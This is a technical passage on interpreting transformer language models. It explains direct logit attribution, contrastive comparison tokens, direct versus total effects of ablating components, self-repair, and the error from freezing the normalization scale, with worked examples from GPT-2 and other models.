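The head's effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the rest of the model. Suppose the other components give "Mary" and "the" logits of 3 and "John" a logit of 0, so the main rival is "the". Adding the head raises the probability of "Mary" from 49% to 87%. If "John" instead has a logit of 3 and "the" a logit of 0, the main rival is "John", and the same head lowers the probability of "Mary" from 49% to 27%. The head's contribution to the logit difference between "Mary" and the main rival has the right sign in both cases, whereas any fixed score for the head would have the wrong sign in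 at least one. This is a reason to compare with the model's most likely alternative unless the question concerns a particular wrong answer.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) found that the choice of comparison token also changes which input words seem important. When the paper used standard methods to explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from", they mostly highlighted "from", which helps explain the "-ing" ending. Contrastive methods highlighted "dog" when explaining why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", and "stop" when the alternative was "walking". On sentences where grammar determines which input word should matter, contrastive scores generally identified that word better than ordinary scores did.

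ALTI-Logit, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, combined this kind of comparison with logit attribution. It splits each attention layer's contribution by source position, then estimates the mixture of input tokens at each position and divides the contribution accordingly. If one position contributes 10 and another 4, and the word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, "upon" receives 5 + 1 = 6. For an input token $s$, a target $w$ and a wrong answer $f$, the contrastive score is

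$$\Delta\text{logit}_{(w-f)\leftarrow s} = \Delta\text{logit}_{w\leftarrow s} - \Delta\text{logit}_{f\leftarrow s}$$

In the Impressionists sentence, logit attribution correctly identified "report" as the word that favours "has" over "have". Three methods based on gradients or on erasing words did not, and they disagreed with one another. Across grammar tests and IOI, logit attribution matched the expected words better than those methods. Tracking the mixtures helped most when the decisive word was far from the prediction. These tests show that the scores agree with grammar, but not that the model relied on the same words.

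The choice of wrong answer sometimes matters less. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied failures on realistic benchmarks and tried three other token pairs for each of 12 cases. On average, 7.51 of the ten input tokens with the largest positive contributions stayed the same. The sample is small, and a stable top ten doesn't rule out sign changes among the other tokens. Finding a suitable comparison was often harder. On two of the four benchmarks, the study excluded about two thirds of the failures because no token met its strict criterion, which was based on whether the model could recover from the error.

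When researchers compare attribution with an intervention, they should also keep the same pair of tokens. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) fixes the answer and its highest-scoring rival before intervening, because switching to whichever rival is strongest afterwards would add another source of abrupt changes. Oskin instead uses the answer's lead over whichever rival is currently strongest, which reaches zero exactly when the prediction changes. That lead suits a test of whether a removal changed the answer, but direct attribution explains the logit difference between two fixed tokens.

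### How much negative contribution a random token receives

Even the token a model predicts can have a large total of negative contributions, so such a total is not evidence that the model rejected the token. Oskin tested this by scoring individual neurons and attention channels (single coordinates within a head) with centred logits. In a model Oskin trained with GPT-2 Small's architecture, the negative contributions to the predicted token were typically twenty times the net total. The 53 largest contributors were enough to reach 90% of the net total, while reaching 90% of the sum of absolute contributions took 23,971 components.

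To see whether the negative side says anything about a particular token, Oskin collected pairs of positions with the same last four tokens but different confident predictions. At the second position, the first position's prediction had lost. Oskin divided the negative contributions to this losing token by its positive ones, then did the same for another token among the model's top fifty and for a random token from the vocabulary. The median ratios were:

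| Model | Losing token | Another plausible token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

In GPT-2, the losing token's ratio of opposition to support was 0.86. A random token's ratio was higher, so 0.86 isn't a sign of unusually strong opposition. The losing token's net contribution was usually positive, and it lost because the winner's was larger.

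A ratio near 1 for random tokens partly results from centring, which makes each component's contributions sum to zero over the vocabulary. The comparison with another plausible token is therefore more informative, and in that comparison the ratios differed by at most 0.02.

Removing components gave a similar result. In GPT-2, removing the eight components that most opposed the losing token raised its logit by 1.6, and the equivalent removal for another plausible token raised that token's logit by 1.8. Many components write much the same thing at every position. These constant parts made up about half of the contributions in GPT-2, but subtracting them did not change the conclusions.

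A negative term therefore needs a control before it counts as evidence that a component lowers a specific token. Oskin's medians cover thousands of components, so they don't rule out individual heads that lower particular tokens, such as the negative heads in the IOI circuit. For a single head, the control can be its contribution to other plausible tokens on the same prompt. If a head contributes −0.5 to "John" and about −0.5 to every other name, it is lowering names in general.

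## Direct, indirect and total effects, and why they come apart

With a suitable comparison token, direct attribution shows how much a component contributed to the model's prediction. If the component were removed, the new prediction would depend on which other parts of the model the experimenter allows to change in response.

Researchers in medicine and social science had to choose between measuring direct and total effects long before transformers existed. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which first appeared in 2001, Pearl (2013) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots). The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy makes thrombosis more likely. The pill's direct effect would then be harmful, its indirect effect through preventing pregnancy protective, and its total effect possibly close to zero. A language model component has similarly opposed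 effects if it raises a token's logit directly and also causes a later component to lower it.

### The network as a causal graph

McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a causal graph. Each component's output is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second component reads the first one's output. The prompt $u$ determines every value in the graph. The operation $\text{do}(Z=z')$ overwrites node $Z$ with the value $z'$, regardless of its inputs, and the rest of the network then computes as usual.

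Let $Y$ be the output of interest, such as a logit difference, and let $Y(u)$ be its value in the unmodified run, where $Z$ has the value $z$. The *total effect* of changing $Z$ to $z'$ is

$$\text{TE} = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z=z')) - Y(u)$$

All later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream. An ordinary ablation measures this effect.

For the *direct effect*, the experimenter also resets every other component $M$ to its value $m(u)$ from the unmodified run:

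$$\text{DE} = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z=z',\, M=m(u))) - Y(u)$$

The *indirect effect* reverses the arrangement. $Z$ keeps its normal value, while the other components take the values $m_{z'}(u)$ that they would have had if $Z$ had been $z'$:

$$\text{IE} = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z=z,\, M=m_{z'}(u))) - Y(u)$$

This is Pearl's version. McGrath and colleagues' formula takes the other components' values from the alternative prompt, which would include changes that $Z$ did not cause. All three effects are calculated as the value after the change minus the value before it, so removing a helpful component usually gives a negative number.

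These definitions are hard to apply in medicine because they require observing the same patient both with and without the treatment. With a network, researchers can run the same prompt twice and copy saved activations from one run to the other. McGrath and colleagues point out that the network's causal structure is also completely known, down to the individual parameters. However, the parameters and activations have no obvious meaning.

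The model computes each prediction from the residual stream at a single position, so a component at any earlier position has a direct effect of exactly zero. It can affect the prediction only through attention heads that carry its information forward.

### Why direct attribution is a direct effect

Suppose a component writes $c$, the other components write $d_1, d_2, \dots$, and the final scale stays frozen at $S$. In the earlier notation, the logit or logit difference is

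$$Y(u) = \frac{c\cdot\tilde u + \sum_j d_j\cdot\tilde u}{S} + \tilde b$$

Now replace $c$ with $\tilde c$ and hold every $d_j$ fixed. All the other terms cancel when one subtracts the original value, which leaves

$$\text{DE} = \frac{\tilde c\cdot\tilde u}{S} - \frac{c\cdot\tilde u}{S}$$

Under zero ablation, $\tilde c = 0$, so the direct effect is minus the component's direct logit attribution. (McGrath and colleagues omit the minus sign, although their definitions imply it.) A contribution of +2 therefore means that deleting the component while holding everything else fixed, including the divisor, would lower the logit by exactly 2.

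Resample ablation adds the replacement's own attribution, $\tilde c\cdot\tilde u/S$. McGrath and colleagues argue that this term is usually negligible because the output from a well-chosen alternative prompt should not strongly promote the original answer. On average, their replacements reduced the ablated layer's contribution to about zero.

The extra term matters if a component writes much the same vector on every prompt. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit, and 0.3 of this is constant. Resample ablation removes only the other 0.2, so the logit falls by 0.2 even if no later component changes its output. Comparing that fall with the original 0.5 would wrongly suggest that later components had offset 0.3 of the loss. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair using the change in the head's direct effect, which avoids this error, but for convenience they often plot the original direct effect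 instead. Oskin found that constant parts made up about half of all contributions in GPT-2, so it is worth checking how much this substitution changes the results.

The same algebra gives the total effect. If the later components respond by writing $\tilde d_j$ instead of $d_j$, then at a frozen scale

$$\text{TE} = \frac{(\tilde c - c)\cdot\tilde u}{S} + \sum_j \frac{(\tilde d_j - d_j)\cdot\tilde u}{S}$$

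The sum on the right is the indirect effect, and each term is the change in one later component's direct attribution. Researchers can therefore locate the indirect effect by comparing direct attributions before and after an ablation. McGrath and colleagues used this method to find the layers that compensated.

Wendler similarly splits the logits into what a head writes and what later layers write, and calls the second part the indirect effect. But the later layers would write something even without the head, so the head's indirect effect is only the change it causes in their output.

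The algebra does not guarantee that the indirect effect is small. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* therefore assumes separately that the gap between the removed heads' attributions and the effect of ablating them is small. When this assumption holds, attribution predicts the result of ablation to within that gap.

### When one head responds to another

The four-entry model from the worked example shows how the effects can differ. Head A wrote $(6,0,1,1)$ and head B wrote $(-3,0,0,0)$. With a divisor of 3, A contributed +2 to the logit difference, B contributed −1, and the model's logit difference was 4/3.

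Now suppose that B always writes minus half of A's first entry. Deleting A then silences B too. If the MLP's output doesn't change, only the embedding and the MLP are left:

$$(1,1,1,0) + (1,0,1,0) = (2,1,2,0)$$

At the frozen scale the logit difference is $(2-1)/3 = 1/3$, so it has fallen by 1. The direct effect of deleting A is −2, the indirect effect through B is +1, and the total effect is −1. (In a real run the divisor would change as well.)

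| Deleted | Logit difference afterwards | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4/3 | |
| Head A | 1/3 | −1 |
| Head B | 7/3 | +1 |
| Both heads | 1/3 | −1 |

Deleting both A and B lowers the logit by 1. Their direct attributions, +2 and −1, sum to +1, which matches that loss, but the total effects of deleting each one separately sum to zero. Direct attributions add up because each counts only what one component wrote, whereas total effects can overlap. Deleting A also removes B's output, so B's contribution is counted in both total effects.

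Attribution correctly measures A's own output but gives the wrong value for the effect of deleting A. It also can't show that B depends on A, because the attributions would be the same if B wrote −3 on every prompt.

### Acting through others, erasure and self-repair

To show how a component with a large direct effect can have no total effect, McGrath and colleagues use a toy model with one component $x$ and one later component $f$:

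$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad x(u)=u$$

Ablation sets $x$ to zero. In one version, the later component always cancels the earlier one:

$$f(x,u) = -x \qquad \text{(erasure)}$$

The output is then zero with or without the ablation. In another version, the later component does nothing unless something has disturbed $x$, in which case it supplies the missing value:

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x=u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{(self-repair)}$$

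Here the output stays at $u$. A third pattern is a component that acts only through others. It writes in a direction that the unembedding ignores, so it drops out of the sum, but a later component reads it and writes the answer: $y = f(x,u) = x$. With $u=2$, the three patterns give:

| Pattern | Unmodified output (direct + later) | Output after ablation | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
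|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only through others | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Erasure and self-repair produce the same direct and total effects but should be interpreted in opposite ways. Under erasure, the zero total effect is the better guide to the component's importance, because its contribution never reached the output. Under self-repair, the component did produce the output of the unmodified run, but ablating it activates a substitute that keeps the output unchanged. The two cases can be distinguished by the later component's attribution in the unmodified run, which is −2 under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

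Real components can combine these patterns or show them only partly. For example, head B erases half of what head A contributes. Later components can also make the loss worse, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. The total effect is then larger than the direct effect.

In some neurons, the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, much as they do in the toy models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied a fast gradient-based estimate of total effects and looked for neurons it missed. They ran Pythia-12B on a prompt that gives Barcelona as the city and Spain as the country, and replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a prompt about Beijing and China. Two of the worst misses had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. In the second, the indirect effect must offset more than nine tenths of the direct one. When two large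 effects nearly cancel, a slight error in estimating either can make the estimated total far too small.

These neurons were extreme cases. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, but zero over all neurons and token positions, because most had no direct connection to the output.

In the philosophy of causation, self-repair is a case of preemption, where one cause produces an effect and thereby keeps a backup cause from producing it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) groups preemption with overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient, and argues that both create problems for any intervention method when many simultaneous causes are possible. If either of two heads is enough to produce the output, deleting one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests heads one at a time may dismiss both. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the component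 that produced the output is responsible for it, or the components that would have taken over.

### Which routes count as direct

An early component's output reaches the logits by many routes, and "direct" refers to just one of them. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, make the routes explicit by giving each its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, the output is

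$$x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

where all four copies of $x$ are normally equal. Changing only $x_1$ alters what $f_0$ sends straight to the output. Changing only $x_3$ alters what it sends through $f_1$, and changing both alters everything $f_0$ does. Path patching applies this idea to any chosen set of routes.

Studies differ in what they freeze, so two measurements called "direct effect" may not be comparable. When Wang and colleagues measured a head's direct effect on the logits in GPT-2 Small, they froze all the other heads but recomputed the MLPs and normalization layers. Their measure therefore includes the head's effects through later MLPs, which direct logit attribution leaves out. A head that mainly causes a later MLP to raise the logit for "Mary" could score highly on their measure and have a direct logit attribution near zero.

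### Why the effects may not add up

When the final normalization scale is frozen, the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect, even if the later layers are nonlinear, because those layers finish computing before their outputs enter the final sum. The effects no longer add up exactly if the scale can change or if the researcher measures probabilities instead of logits, because the component's output and the later components' outputs then pass through a nonlinear function together.

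Pearl's general result is

$$\text{TE}(z\to z') = \text{DE}(z\to z') - \text{IE}(z'\to z)$$

In a linear system, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In a nonlinear system, the reverse change can have an effect of a different size, so the total effect may not equal that sum.

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which the direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total effect. A drug activates proteins and then works with them to attack a disease. The drug does nothing while the proteins are inactive, so its direct effect is zero. The activated proteins do nothing without the drug, so its indirect effect is also zero. Yet the drug works, and its total effect comes entirely from the interaction between the drug and the activated proteins.

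Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to describe similar cases. Suppose components A and B feed a component C, and only C connects to the output. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back. If either input is enough (an OR gate), corrupting just one has no effect, but restoring just one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. In both cases, direct attribution would assign the effect to C and none to A or B.

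### Interaction terms in activation patching

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure such interactions by comparing two kinds of patching. Write $Y(a)$ for the output on a clean prompt, $Y(a')$ for the output on a corrupted one, and $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ for a component's outputs on the two prompts. *Noising* patches the corrupted value into the clean run, and *denoising* does the reverse:

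$$\text{noising effect} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The interaction term is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. It measures how much the component's influence depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt.

They treat the prompt as the cause and the component as carrying part of its effect, so they call the noising effect a "natural indirect effect". In McGrath and colleagues' terms, it is the component's total effect with the sign reversed. Definitions of the natural indirect effect also vary within statistics. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) includes the interaction, whereas Pearl's formula leaves it out.

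The size of the interaction depends on three things. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the corresponding difference in everything that bypasses the component in the residual stream. Then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output, a measure of how sharply the later computation curves. If that computation is a straight-line function between the runs, $\bar H$ is zero and so is the interaction. The interaction is also small when the prompts are so similar that $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are small.

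Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the formula on six heads from the IOI circuit by moving each head's output gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The interaction's magnitude grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the clean value. The formula predicts this if the curvature stays fairly constant, because only $\delta_M$ changes.

The choice of prompts also affected the rankings. On a grammar task where the clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word, the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

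With unrelated names, the interaction was often larger than everything else. The table gives average effects on the logit difference in GPT-2 Small over 1,000 prompt pairs. "9.9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the correct name | +2.58 | −2.28 | +0.29 |
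| 9.6 | Copies the correct name | +1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 10.0 | Copies the correct name | +0.82 | −0.44 | +0.38 |
| 8.6 | Steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.02 | +1.24 | +1.21 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.02 | +1.06 | +1.08 |
| 10.7 | Writes against the correct name | −1.61 | +0.37 | −1.25 |

The three heads that copy the correct name had the largest denoising effects of all 144 heads. Ranking the heads by noising effect instead moved head 9.9 from first to 12th and head 9.6 from second to 142nd. Corrupting head 9.6 in the clean run improved the model's average logit difference.

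Heads 8.6 and 5.5 show the opposite pattern. Head 8.6 ranked first by noising and 133rd by denoising, probably because a prompt with three different names has no repeated name for later heads to avoid. Restoring head 8.6 alone is like supplying one input to an AND gate. So neither ranking is a neutral standard for judging direct attribution. A study that used only noising could conclude that direct attribution inflated the role of the name-copying heads, while one that used only denoising could miss most of the heads that the name-copying heads rely on.

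Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the negative interactions "backup compensation", but their follow-up shows that the sign doesn't identify which heads act as backups. They ablated the three name-copying heads together and measured four heads with similar behaviour, which Wang and colleagues had labelled backups. Three had about the same effect as before, but the effect of head 10.2, whose own interaction was only −0.07, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. A single interaction score measures how a head interacts with the whole rest of the model, so finding which particular heads it interacts with requires ablating heads together.

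Ablating heads jointly can have a total effect that their individual scores would not predict. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit contributed 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit was intact. Once the circuit was corrupted, they pushed the output towards the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

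## How much error comes from freezing the normalization scale

Freezing the scale, which Bruijns and colleagues call a "fixed-scale approximation", causes errors when someone uses a component's contribution to predict the effect of removing that component. The removal usually changes the length of the final residual stream, so the final normalization rescales what every other component wrote.

### The scale formula

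Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for the simplest case, in which an ablation changes the final stream but no later component responds. Let $z = x\cdot\tilde u/S$ be the logit without its constant term, which an ablation cannot change. If the ablation adds $\Delta$ to the final stream and the scale becomes $S'$, the new value is

$$z' = \frac{(x+\Delta)\cdot\tilde u}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{x\cdot\tilde u}{S} + \frac{\Delta\cdot\tilde u}{S}\right)$$

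The first term in the brackets is $z$. The second is the direct effect of the ablation at the frozen scale, DE. Subtracting $z$ gives

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablating the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = +0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.21. The change in scale accounts for the entire 0.29 difference between this fall and the expected 0.5, but a researcher might attribute it to a later component.

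Rearranging the formula isolates the error that comes from freezing the scale:

$$\Delta z - \text{DE} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)(z + \text{DE})$$

The error is the proportional change in scale multiplied by the logit that remains without the component. The error therefore depends more on the size of the logit than on the size of the component's contribution, so a small contribution to a large logit can have a very large relative error.

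This is another reason to attribute a logit difference. The average logit difference between the two names in the IOI task was 3.56, so for the same head and ratio of 1.02, the error would be about 0.06 instead of 0.29. Rushing and Nanda centre their logits, which removes any offset that all tokens share, but they note that two tokens' logits can still differ by about 10. A ratio of 1.02 then changes the gap by 0.2, which is not negligible given that they often treat a head's contribution as significant once it exceeds 1.

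### The error can go either way

The four-entry model from the worked example had a final stream of $(5,1,3,1)$, a scale of 3 and a logit difference of 4/3. In the table, we remove one component at a time and keep the other outputs fixed, so removing head A no longer changes head B's output.

| Removed | New scale | Change in logit difference, scale frozen | Change, scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
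| Embedding | 2.29 | 0 | +0.41 |
| Head A | 1.22 | −2 | −2.97 |
| Head B | 4.33 | +1 | +0.28 |
| MLP | 2.35 | −0.33 | −0.05 |

Head B had been cancelling much of what head A wrote. Removing head B therefore increases the norm of the residual stream, and the larger divisor offsets most of the gain in logit difference. Removing the MLP decreases the norm, and the smaller divisor amplifies the remaining logit difference enough to offset most of the loss.

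Removing head A also shortens the stream, but here the frozen scale underestimates the loss. At the frozen scale, the logit difference falls from 4/3 to −2/3, and the smaller divisor then makes it more negative. A shrinking stream therefore offsets a loss only if the logit difference stays positive. The embedding has an attribution of zero, but removing it still changes the logit difference.

These errors are much larger than a single head in a real model would probably cause, because each vector here is a big part of a very short stream.

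The recomputed column takes no extra run of the model. One subtracts the component's saved output from the saved final stream, normalizes the result and applies the unembedding. However, the losses in the last column total 2.32, while the actual logit difference is 1.33. The frozen-scale contributions add up to that difference exactly. A frozen scale is the right choice for dividing a logit among components, but a recomputed scale is better for predicting the effect of removing one.

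### Why ablation tends to shrink the stream

Write the final stream as a component's output $c$ plus everything else, $r$. Its squared length is

$$\|r + c\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + 2\,r\cdot c + \|c\|^2$$

Zero ablation deletes the last two terms. Their sum is positive unless $c$ points fairly strongly against the rest of the stream, as head B does, so removing a component usually shortens the stream. Resample ablation replaces $c$ with another output, so the stream shrinks only if the replacement is shorter than $c$ or less aligned with the rest of the stream.

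Rushing and Nanda suggest that the original output often points in the same direction as the other components' outputs, because components tend to be correlated. When a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components probably promote it too. There is no reason to expect the same alignment from a replacement taken from unrelated text.

They tested this on one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using a million tokens of the model's training text. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest, they compared the scale before and after ablation. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 90.66% of those tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, so the percentages do not describe a typical head.

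Pythia-160M is convenient for this test because the attention heads and MLP in each layer run in parallel on the same input. A head in the last layer is therefore followed only by the final normalization, so any gap between its direct effect and the change in the logit must come from the normalization scale. For one head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

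In GPT-2 Small, zero ablation changed the normalization scale far more than the other two methods did for one last-layer head, but all three changed it by similar amounts for another. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, freezing the normalization during ablations, or using path patching.

### The 30% estimate

When a head in an earlier layer is ablated, the outputs of later heads and MLPs also change. Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in those components' direct contributions and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final normalization scale. On the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, the change in scale compensated for around 30% of the head's direct effect, averaged across many layers and models.

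That figure depends heavily on how they processed the data. Self-repair varies so much between tokens that averaging the raw ratios over all tokens gave extreme values with no sensible interpretation, so they kept only the tokens with large direct effects and capped each ratio between 0 and 100%. The lower cap raises the average because it counts every case in which the scale made the loss worse as zero, while the upper cap lowers it. They note that the scale could produce the same average by offsetting the whole direct effect in 30% of cases, and they treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

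The paper measures this error as a share of the head's direct effect, but elsewhere calls it a share of self-repair. In the earlier example, the head has a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3. Thirty percent of the direct effect is 0.15, or half of the self-repair, while 30% of the self-repair is only 0.09.

### A 49% error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error without looking at self-repair. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they calculated the usual attribution to the correct token's logit. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalization and recorded how far the logit fell. They call this second number the direct effect, so their direct effect includes the change in scale. Their error measure is

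$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i |\text{DLA}_i - \text{DE}_i|}{\sum_i |\text{DE}_i|}$$

On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the error was 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The two heads in the worked example have an error of 52%.

The average error is half the average effect, but Baroni and colleagues found no consistent proportion between an individual head's error and its effect. The scale error depends on the logit that remains after the head's output is subtracted, so it need not shrink for heads that contribute little, and the average covers all 144 heads. Subtracting a head's output is also a zero ablation, which tends to disturb the scale more than other ablation methods do. The error was measured on a single token's logit. If that logit included GPT-2's shared offset, some of the error would be a shift in all logits together, which doesn't affect the prediction.

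Rescaling had a smaller effect in a study of newer models under different conditions. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted sentences from yes-or-no questions and their supporting passages, then split the change in the log-odds between the two answers into a part at the original scale and a part due to rescaling. Across several Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, the rescaling part was between 6.0% and 16.2% as large as the original-scale part. The two parts had opposite signs in about half of cases, so rescaling did not consistently offset the change.

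The log-odds exclude any shared offset. Deleting a sentence also leaves the model with an ordinary input, so there is less reason to expect the final stream to shrink systematically. But in this experiment, the part computed at the original scale includes every change in the later layers' outputs, so the 6–16% range does not estimate the error in a single head's attribution.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

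If normalization divided by the same constant on every input, removing a component could not change the scale, and the error from freezing it would disappear. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, created a version of GPT-2 Small that works this way. The standard deviation of the residual stream varies little between most tokens, so a fixed average seemed a plausible replacement for the value LayerNorm computes for each token.

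Replacing all 25 LayerNorm layers at once broke the model irreparably. Heimersheim replaced them gradually while continuing to train the model, first those before the MLPs, then those before attention, and finally the one before the unembedding. The first token of a text and the markers between documents have much larger standard deviations, so Heimersheim used a separate constant for them until near the end. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

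Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. They added a training penalty that pushed the final stream toward a similar standard deviation at every position. An earlier procedure without the penalty had worked on GPT-2 Small but not on larger models. As a control, they trained copies for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place.

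The table shows the average loss on The Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding sequences that contain symbols absent from the fine-tuning data. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
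| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by between 0.009 and 0.065 relative to the control, and training for longer did not close the gap. Heimersheim roughly estimates from scaling laws that a loss increase of 0.05 is like shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

The error can be much larger on unfamiliar inputs. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Three of the 10,000 samples caused the high average. They contained tokens or token combinations missing from the fine-tuning data, such as tabs after a line break, and the loss on single tokens reached the millions. This probably happened because a fixed divisor does not increase to offset a residual stream with an unusually large norm.

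More recently, Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 LayerNorm layers from a GPT-2-sized model with modified attention and MLPs, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. The removal involved 5,000 extra training steps, which may have offset part of the increase. Somani wanted to prove that small changes to the final stream could not alter the model's choice of answer. Without normalization, a change to the stream shifts the gap between two logits by exactly the dot product of that change with the difference between their unembedding directions, which makes the proof much simpler.

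### What the removal fixes

Baroni and colleagues measured a direct attribution error of 0.00% in GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm. This result was guaranteed, because the two quantities they compared have the same formula when the divisor is constant. The control, which had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm, had an error of 58%, so the extra training did not remove the error.

They had also expected an improvement in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching for many components at once. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly as one activation replaces another. Normalization is an obvious possible cause when the estimate is wrong. If a patch mainly increases the length of the residual stream vector without changing its direction, normalization cancels most of the change and the gradient is close to zero.

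Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching estimates with activation patching results on 480 IOI prompts. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to be especially inaccurate. The version without LayerNorm was no better than the control, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). They conclude that other nonlinearities probably cause most of the error. A patch at an early layer still passes through the later attention patterns and MLPs, which are nonlinear with or without LayerNorm. A direct effect bypasses these, so the final normalization is the only nonlinear step in its path.

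Removing LayerNorm makes attribution exact for direct effects but not for total effects, because components can still affect the output through later components. The removal eliminates only one indirect route, in which a component changes the scale of later components' inputs through the normalization layers inside the network. Attribution graphs, a later method, also freeze these inner scales.

### Neurons that act through the scale

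Some neurons in the last layer affect the output mostly by changing the normalization scale, so direct attribution captures little of their effect. They are called entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's output, which measures how spread out its probabilities are.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how entropy neurons work in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but the unembedding maps about a dozen of them to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write large vectors into these directions. This adds almost nothing to any token's logit directly, but it increases the stream's norm, so the final normalization shrinks everything else. If the divisor grows by a third, a logit difference of 4 becomes 3, and the odds between the two tokens fall from about 55 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The model becomes less confident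 without changing the order of the tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer twice, once with the final normalization scale frozen and once with it free to change. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference to the effect on the loss. For six entropy neurons it made a large difference, and in some cases the frozen-scale effect was only a small fraction of the full one. The result for the random neurons suggests that freezing the scale does little harm to direct attribution for most single neurons.

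One of the six, neuron 2378, is especially active when a text repeats itself. The researchers followed 100 tokens of ordinary text with an exact copy. During the copy, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident, because its induction heads can find what came next the first time. When the researchers capped the neuron's activation at its first-half average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

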